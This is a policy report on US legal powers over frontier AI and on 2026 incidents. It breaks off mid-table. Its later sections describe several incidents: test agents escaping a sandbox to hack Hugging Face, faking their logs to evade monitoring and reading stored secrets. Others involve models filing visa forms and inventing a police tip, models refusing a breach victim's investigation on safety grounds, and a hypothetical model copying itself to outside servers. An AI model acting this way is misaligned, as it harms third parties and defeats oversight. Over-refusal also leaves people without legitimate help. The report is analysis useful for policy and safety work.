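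The other reply is to charge companies heavily for near misses while they can still pay. In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposed that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been enormous, courts should be able to add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. In the example, the company's expected bill falls $900 million a year short of the harm. If it has a near miss about once every twenty years, damages of $18 billion each time would make up the difference.

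American courts would struggle to award that much. Punitive damages normally require malice or reckless disregard for others, though Weil would relax that condition. The Supreme Court has also said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the injury, which would usually limit them to less than $100 million for a hack that cost its victim $10 million. Juries may consider the harm the defendant's conduct was likely to cause, but the Court ruled in 2007 that they may not punish a company directly for injuring people who aren't part of the lawsuit. In a near catastrophe, that would be almost everyone at risk. Penalties on that scale would also give companies a strong reason to hide their near misses, so the plan would need to make companies report accidents.

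## Can the government already stop a dangerous model?

Courts award damages after harm has occurred, so officials cannot use them to stop a dangerous model immediately. No federal statute gives the president or an agency a general power to halt the training, internal use or release of a frontier model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company had withdrawn its two most powerful models worldwide. The department relied on export law, though lawyers doubt that the law gives it this authority. The other possible sources of authority are laws on defence production, foreign emergencies, foreign technology and government purchasing.

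### What Trump meant

According to Acharya and Jackson, Trump wrote on 14 September that his administration had "stopped AI 'people' from doing bad, or potentially bad, 'things,' like Dario", referring to Anthropic's chief executive. He didn't say which action he meant, and the administration had taken two against Anthropic by then. In March the Pentagon excluded the company from defence work, and in June the Commerce Department restricted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Trump most likely meant the June action, because the Pentagon's exclusion left Anthropic free to build and sell new models, including Fable 5, which it released while the exclusion was in force.

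### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of a federal order. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived on 12 June and required it to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed the directive, according to *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The order allowed Americans to keep their access. But Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

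The two sides disagree about the reason. David Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It described the technique as asking the model to read one codebase and repair the flaws in it, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

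Anthropic had shown the government the model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. Taking part in this voluntary review did not protect the company from a compulsory order a few days later.

The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

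### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can immediately require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter. The bureau doesn't have to consult the public or publish the letter. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the breadth of the Anthropic order was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

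Under US export law, giving a foreigner controlled technology counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, even if it happens inside the United States. A model's weights fit this rule best, but customers never receive the weights, only the model's answers from the company's servers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that such an exchange "releases" any technology. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't enough to count as a release. Its deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The department could reply that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Anthropic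 itself has complained about this practice.

Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that particular answers could count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign access would need evidence that the company's filters don't work. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that current law doesn't clearly cover it.

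The finding behind the letter did not match its contents well. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners from all countries. It also cited a provision allowing "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision fits better, but it does little to define what makes a model too dangerous to use.

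A company could ask a court to rule that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Other challenges are harder, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual judicial review of agencies. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued over the directive on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

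Even if the department reads the law correctly, it can't use export controls to order American employees to stop training a model in Texas. It could bar their foreign colleagues from the weights, which might slow the work badly, but Rozenshtein points out that those colleagues could include the people needed to fix the problem. Chip controls can keep an advanced processor out of China, but they don't affect one already running in an American data centre.

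### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the company's own limits on its Claude models. Anthropic, which had a $200 million defence contract, refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". When the talks failed, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain.

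Hegseth formalized the decision on 3 March, using two statutes. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets an agency exclude a supplier if it finds a significant supply-chain risk, needs the exclusion to protect national security and has no less intrusive measure reasonably available. The agency can skip the usual notice if there is an urgent national security interest. The second statute applies only to the Pentagon and requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system.

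Two courts reached different results:

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the Pentagon's action on 26 March, along with Trump's instruction to all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, as Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reported. On 27 August she ruled the designation under the second statute unlawful and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. National security, she wrote, is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).
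- In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to pause the exclusion under the 2018 Act, and on 25 September it upheld that exclusion by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the Act covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. It also found no link between the exclusion and Anthropic's public statements on AI safety.

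Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The surviving exclusion is a weak way to stop a model. It lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. Other agencies can still buy Anthropic's products, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and so can the public. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the company's products. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since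 the exclusion.

This case is also odd evidence that the government can restrain a reckless developer. The Pentagon acted because Anthropic wouldn't remove two safeguards. Under the majority's reading, training a model to refuse dangerous requests can itself be a supply-chain risk.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, gives the president power to get things made by American companies at home. The president can make them accept federal contracts and put those contracts ahead of other work when national defence requires it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In February, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, lawyers discussed whether it could demand Claude without the contract's restrictions or force the company to retrain the model. The answer depends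 on the exact demand, according to an analysis reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

The Act also lets the president "allocate" materials, services and facilities. A government lawyer might argue that the president could use this power to assign a developer's computing capacity to defence work, leaving none for the dangerous model. No president has tried this with AI. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. A model is hardly scarce if it can be copied at almost no cost, but the chips that run it may be.

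According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the Act once gave the president a more direct power, to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. The president couldn't easily requisition property without a statute. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in wartime because Congress hadn't authorised it.

The Defense Production Act may be more useful for finding out about a danger than for stopping it. Biden's reporting requirement for developers rested on the Act, and Trump could restore that requirement with a signature if the Act is in force. Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration was still directing money from it to energy projects three weeks later, which suggests that Congress had extended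 it again. A stopgap law signed on 2 September extends various expiring powers until 11 December, but it is unclear whether the Act's powers are among them.

### Emergency powers and foreign technology

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to block transactions and freeze property within hours. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The transaction or property must also involve a foreign interest. The president could use the Act to stop a developer from serving customers in a hostile country, or to cut off a foreign company hosting a stolen model. The Act is much harder to use against an American company training a model at home for its own use, although government lawyers might argue that the company's foreign investors satisfy the foreign-interest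 requirement.

The Act exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, from sanctions. Two federal judges relied on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok. A developer would argue that a model's answers deserve the same protection.

A 2019 executive order issued under the same Act lets the Commerce Department ban technology supplied by companies tied to a "foreign adversary" if it finds an unacceptable risk. The department used this power against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024 and could use it against a Chinese model. The Harvard Law Review calls the order a poor basis for restricting Anthropic because it was designed for imports. The process is also slow for an emergency, since affected companies normally get 30 days to respond before a final decision.

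| Power | Training in the United States | Use inside the company | Release | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Can bar foreign staff from the weights | The same | Can block foreign users, if access counts as an export | Hours |
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, by reassigning computing capacity; untested | The same | Doubtful | Days, if the Act is in force |
| Emergency economic powers | Only with a foreign interest | The same | Can block some foreign dealings | Hours, after an emergency is declared |
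| Foreign-technology rules | No, for a US developer | No | Can ban an adversary's model | Usually months |
| Procurement exclusion | No | No | Only for defence work | Days to order, months to carry out |

### Two readings of these powers

An official who thinks the state has enough power can fairly say that an unclear law worked in June, because Anthropic complied the same evening, while disputing the reasons. Judges are also reluctant to overrule the executive during a crisis. When the appeals court refused to pause the Pentagon's exclusion in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in an active military conflict, according to SupplyChainBrain. A developer that received an urgent order might well have to obey it for months before getting a final ruling.

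The other side objects that there are no rules for using this power. Neither the export statute nor the June letter set a level of danger at which a model must be withdrawn. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the restriction on a company he had been fighting since February. The order may still have been justified, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it was, and a rival developer couldn't learn from it what to fix.

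Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties told the appeals court in October that its ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor", MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported. They also warned that no company could promise to develop AI safely if it might be excluded over any safeguard the Pentagon disliked.

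Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants it based on a statute with a transparent process and technical evidence. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view two years earlier in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. They found the Defense Production Act, export controls and emergency economic powers promising for some purposes, but thought a robust tracking and licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation.

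I think the second reading is stronger for any danger officials can foresee, because they could write a standard for it in advance. Broad powers have some value against a danger nobody has foreseen, though their gaps matter more when time is short.

### An example: a Friday afternoon

Suppose officials learn that an unreleased model is copying itself from an American developer's network to rented servers in Ohio and Germany. They might not have found out, because no federal rule requires the developer to tell them.

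Officials' best option is to call the developer and the companies that own the servers. The developer can shut down the original model, and the server companies can delete the copies, without a federal order. If everyone agrees and the shutdown works, the emergency could end the same day. But the developer might say that the copying is a harmless fault in a test and that it needs to keep the model running to study the fault.

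By early evening the Commerce Department could send an "is informed" letter. It would have a stronger legal case than it did in June, because moving weights to Germany looks much more like an export than answering a customer's question does. The letter could forbid further transfers abroad and bar foreign employees from the weights, but it wouldn't clearly oblige the American staff to switch off the original, and it wouldn't remove the copy in Ohio. Because an unreleased model has no customers, the practical difficulty that turned the June order into a worldwide shutdown wouldn't arise.

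The FBI could deal with the Ohio server that night if its owner consented. Otherwise agents would need a warrant, which a judge on call can issue within hours. There is a loose precedent from 2021, when the FBI obtained court permission to delete hackers' code from hundreds of privately owned email servers. But agents would have to show probable cause of a crime, which would be difficult if no human intended the copying. For the German server, they would need help from its owner or the German authorities. CISA could issue an emergency directive to protect federal civilian networks, but it couldn't give orders to the developer.

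On Saturday the president could declare a national emergency and block dealings with the foreign host. He could also use the Defense Production Act to make cloud and security companies put the government's containment work first, which is close to the Act's normal purpose. Reassigning the developer's computing capacity would be a much bolder step, and the developer could ask a judge to block it before Monday.

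A judge would probably hesitate to let a spreading model be turned back on. The government might therefore keep the model shut down for a few days with a legally doubtful order, if officials were willing to issue one and the developer could carry it out. No such order would help if the developer could no longer shut the model down, or if undiscovered copies already existed.

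## What do state laws require, and can Washington override them?

Three states impose most of the binding duties that American law places specifically on frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. These laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious accidents, but they don't let officials keep a dangerous model off the market. The Trump administration opposes such laws and has threatened states with lawsuits and lost funding, but it would need Congress to displace a valid state law outright.

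### Three similar laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they test for catastrophic risk, respond to the risks they find, protect their model weights and manage models that they use only internally. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about their models, but they too must report serious accidents.

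The law sets no level of safety that a model must reach, but it requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. The commitments in a framework are therefore legally binding until the company changes them, which it can do if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could drop a pledge to pause training, as Anthropic did in February, and stay within the law by explaining why.

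New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also adopted California's revenue threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits outside audits and whistleblower protections. But New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting accidents, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable general power.

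Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes these as compliance audits, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had fully followed a weak plan. The duty is still firmer than the Accord's, because a company that hires no auditor can face a fine. However, the audits and the duty to have a safety framework don't begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

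| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Must publish | A safety framework; a report with each new model | A safety plan; transparency reports | A safety framework; a report with each new model |
| Must report serious accidents within | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
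| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |

California added to its own law in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills to strengthen AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, began as proposals for independent checks. The early version of SB 813 had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that of AB 1405 created a public register of AI auditors. Such a register could help with the audits that Illinois requires.

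### Gaps in California's law

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a model, or the theft of its weights, only if it causes death or injury. If a foreign government copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. The law's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which also covers thefts that cause only a loss of property.

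The fines are small. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it. The penalty clause also covers only large developers, so a start-up that trains a frontier model must report its accidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't. New York's penalties also apply to large developers, according to the summary in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

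California keeps incident reports confidential, which may encourage companies to be frank. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an anonymized summary each year. The office can also pass individual reports to federal officials, who receive no mandatory reports of their own.

### Enforcement so far

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework promised for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. But it said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work alone for long periods, and it believed this one couldn't. California has announced no penalty. Whoever was right, the dispute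 exposed a weakness in making companies obey rules they write themselves, since a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did not lead to a report under SB 53 either. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local (2026). The attack plainly did not meet the threshold for injuries, since there were none. Whether the clause on deception applied is more debatable. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, except in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and they were being tested on hacking rather than deception. The state would still have had to show that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which OpenAI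 could have disputed.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but they also want California to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

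California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. He claims unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), and news reports mention no claim under SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents into other people's systems. He says the company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. He also says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered his office's detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory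 has found.

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents once each, that would be $200,000 per defendant, though the total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements to customers. The orders Bonta wants could matter more than the money. He has asked a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for fines, so if the court accepts the state's argument, California's general consumer law may give it more control over OpenAI's testing than its AI safety law does. No court has yet ruled on the argument.

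Republican states are investigating too. Iowa's attorney general leads a group of 15 states, including Texas and Utah, that has asked OpenAI for information about the attack, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

### The December order

In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, before SB 53 had taken effect, Trump told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

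The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law. An executive order can override it only by carrying out a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the president, and no statute lets him set aside state rules on AI safety. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts follow an international court's judgment. Federal agencies can sometimes displace state law with regulations, but they too need authority from Congress. Threats to withhold federal grants raise a similar problem, because Congress decides the grants' conditions.

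So the task force has to argue that the state laws are unconstitutional. It could argue that they burden interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023 when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. Free speech may be a more promising argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to publish opinions about a contested subject.

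The task force does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws by early December. Elon Musk's xAI has challenged other state AI laws, suing California over a law on disclosing training data and, in April 2026, Colorado over its AI Act (Simpson 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*). In the California case, xAI argues that the state is forcing it to speak and to reveal trade secrets. Bahrad Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, expects opponents of other transparency laws to use the same arguments. The trade-secrets claim would be weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

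SB 53 also gives way to federal authority in some cases. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. For example, if the Pentagon bought a model on terms that required secrecy, the developer might not have to publish its risk assessments for that model. The state can also accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

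### The framework of March 2026

Congress could override state AI laws by statute, which the order can't do. It had already considered a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws, but dropped it in July 2025 after opposition from officials including Bonta, who described his letters to congressional leaders in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. On 20 March 2026 the White House tried again with a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House argues that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security.

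Under the framework, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. They could not penalise a developer for someone else's illegal use of its model. Congress would not create a new federal body to write AI rules. Existing regulators would handle AI in their own industries, and companies would lead work on standards. The framework's only proposal for frontier models is that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand them and plan for the dangers, in consultation with developers.

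If Congress enacted the framework as written, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would probably lose their main provisions, because they regulate how companies develop and test models. The framework proposes no federal safety plans, audits or accident reports to replace them. Bonta's suit against OpenAI might survive in part, because the claim about misleading statements rests on a general consumer law. But OpenAI could argue that a court order about how it tests unreleased models would amount to regulating AI development.

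### Utah's "unfixable" bill

The administration has been more effective at stopping bills than at removing laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and former Google employee, introduced HB 286 in the 2026 session. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have made large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. It used California's computing and revenue thresholds, required child protection plans for popular chatbots, and let whistleblowers sue.

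Utah's HB 286 passed a House committee with no votes against it. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The letter had no legal force, but the bill died in the Senate. The White House had rejected the whole bill, including its child protection plans, although the White House framework released five weeks later defended a state's right to protect children.

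In June, after the quarrel, Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote. He had campaigned on more than AI, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of this bill. A week before the primary, he joined 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states in a letter to Congress opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws in a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act. They warned that technology companies would use such a clause "in court to strike down state measures".

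### How different are the state laws?

The administration's main complaint is that companies will face a patchwork of state laws, or "fifty discordant" standards in the framework's words. Companies need lawyers to read each law and staff to comply with it, and a term can mean different things in different states. New York's office can write new rules at any time, and Illinois has already added audits. Another objection is that developers release the same models nationwide, so legislators in three states in effect set policy for people who never voted for them.

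The state laws on frontier safety, though, are closely alike. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and says they have created a national compliance standard in practice. New York rewrote its law partly to match California's, and Illinois modelled SB 315 on both. The revenue threshold also exempts start-ups from the most expensive duties. California's SB 53 itself preempts any rules on catastrophic AI risk that the state's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025.

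Suppose a developer discovers a serious accident at noon on Monday, 1 March 2027, that counts under all three laws but poses no imminent danger to life. New York and Illinois would require a report by about noon on Thursday, and California by 16 March. Illinois requires copies for both its emergency management office and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The developer could write one report, adapt it to each state's form and send it everywhere by Thursday, which would be a small nuisance for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Conflicting rules would be a much bigger problem, for instance if one state required a company to publish something that another required it to keep secret, but the main duties in these three laws don't conflict in that way.

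The patchwork argument is stronger for AI laws in general, which cover subjects from hiring to chatbots and vary much more than frontier-model laws do. It could also become stronger for frontier models if a dozen more states passed laws on them.

Many state officials would welcome a federal law. In September, Bonta and attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate large AI models immediately, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047 in 2024, told Mission Local that he still thinks regulation works better at the federal level, and he wants a federal institute with power over how companies train their models. Congress could end the duplication by putting the states' requirements into a single national law, so someone who objects only to differing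 state laws has no reason to prefer the White House's framework.

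## How did the existing measures work in the 2026 AI break-ins?

The AI break-ins of 2026 tested the federal, state and voluntary measures together. They show how long AI agents could act outside their limits before anyone noticed, and how the victims and the government learned of the break-ins. In each case with a clear record, a company found the problem and a company told public officials. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents can't show whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe.

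### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The test environment was meant to keep them off the open internet, but from 8 July they got out. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems, as OpenAI acknowledged in a technical report on 26 August. They ran their own code on 41 servers and copied four private software repositories. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to an outside assessment by METR that MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) summarises. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

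Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and didn't know whose model was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the company's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The models refused much of the work on safety grounds, so the investigators switched to a Chinese open-weight model. A safeguard against misuse had hindered the victim's investigation, and Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme for trusted defenders only after the attack.

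OpenAI says it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. But two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised on 16 July, after Hugging Face's announcement, that its agent was responsible, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. That would mean OpenAI waited four days to tell Hugging Face instead of one. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained several inaccuracies but didn't specify them.

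In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". The company didn't disclose what data the agents had reached or how long they had been inside, as The Record noted in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Most of the details came in the August report, 46 days after the attack began.

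That report also showed that OpenAI had missed several warnings. Agents had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, and an internal team saw some of this at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. It took the system offline, made repairs and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents got out again the next day. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

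The agents also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool. They were still extending their access on 19 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its servers six days earlier, but nobody had stopped the agents at their source.

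### Anthropic's incidents and the government websites

Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own tests in July, starting with its hacking tests. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Two of the three hadn't noticed the breaches and might never have found out if Anthropic hadn't looked. Axios reported that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

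By 25 September, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). Probing a site is less serious than breaking into it, but the agents' targets now included the government.

Anthropic extended its review to tests in which its models were allowed to use the internet, and found that they had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. The department processed none of them, and the models had not hacked its systems. MeriTalk (2026), citing The New York Times, dates the incomplete forms to between May and August 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts 19 of them in August 2025, which would make the delay more than a year. That year is probably a mistake,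 because HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* also dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026.

Anthropic also found that on 18 July a Claude model taking a test had submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. The model came across a website asking for information about the case and invented a sighting near the scene. A spam filter caught the tip before any detective saw it. Anthropic said the model had only been producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If the filter had let the tip through, detectives would have had to check it regardless of the model's intent.

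Anthropic described the real-world effects as minimal. It had already cut off live internet access for some high-risk tests, and it then extended this to all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught this behaviour.

### Dates and delays

All dates in the table are in 2026. "Unclear" means that public accounts conflict or leave the date open.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it, and when | Victim told | Government told | Made public |
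|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by about 13 July; OpenAI on 19 July | 20 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic, in July | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| Government sites (OpenAI) | Summer | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By 25 September |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, in late September | 8 October | 8 October | By 10 October |
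| Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | 7 October | 7 October | By 10 October |

The next table shows how long the developers took. For Hugging Face, the count starts on 11 July.

| Incident | Event to the developer's discovery | Discovery to telling the victim | Total | Legal consequence by early December |
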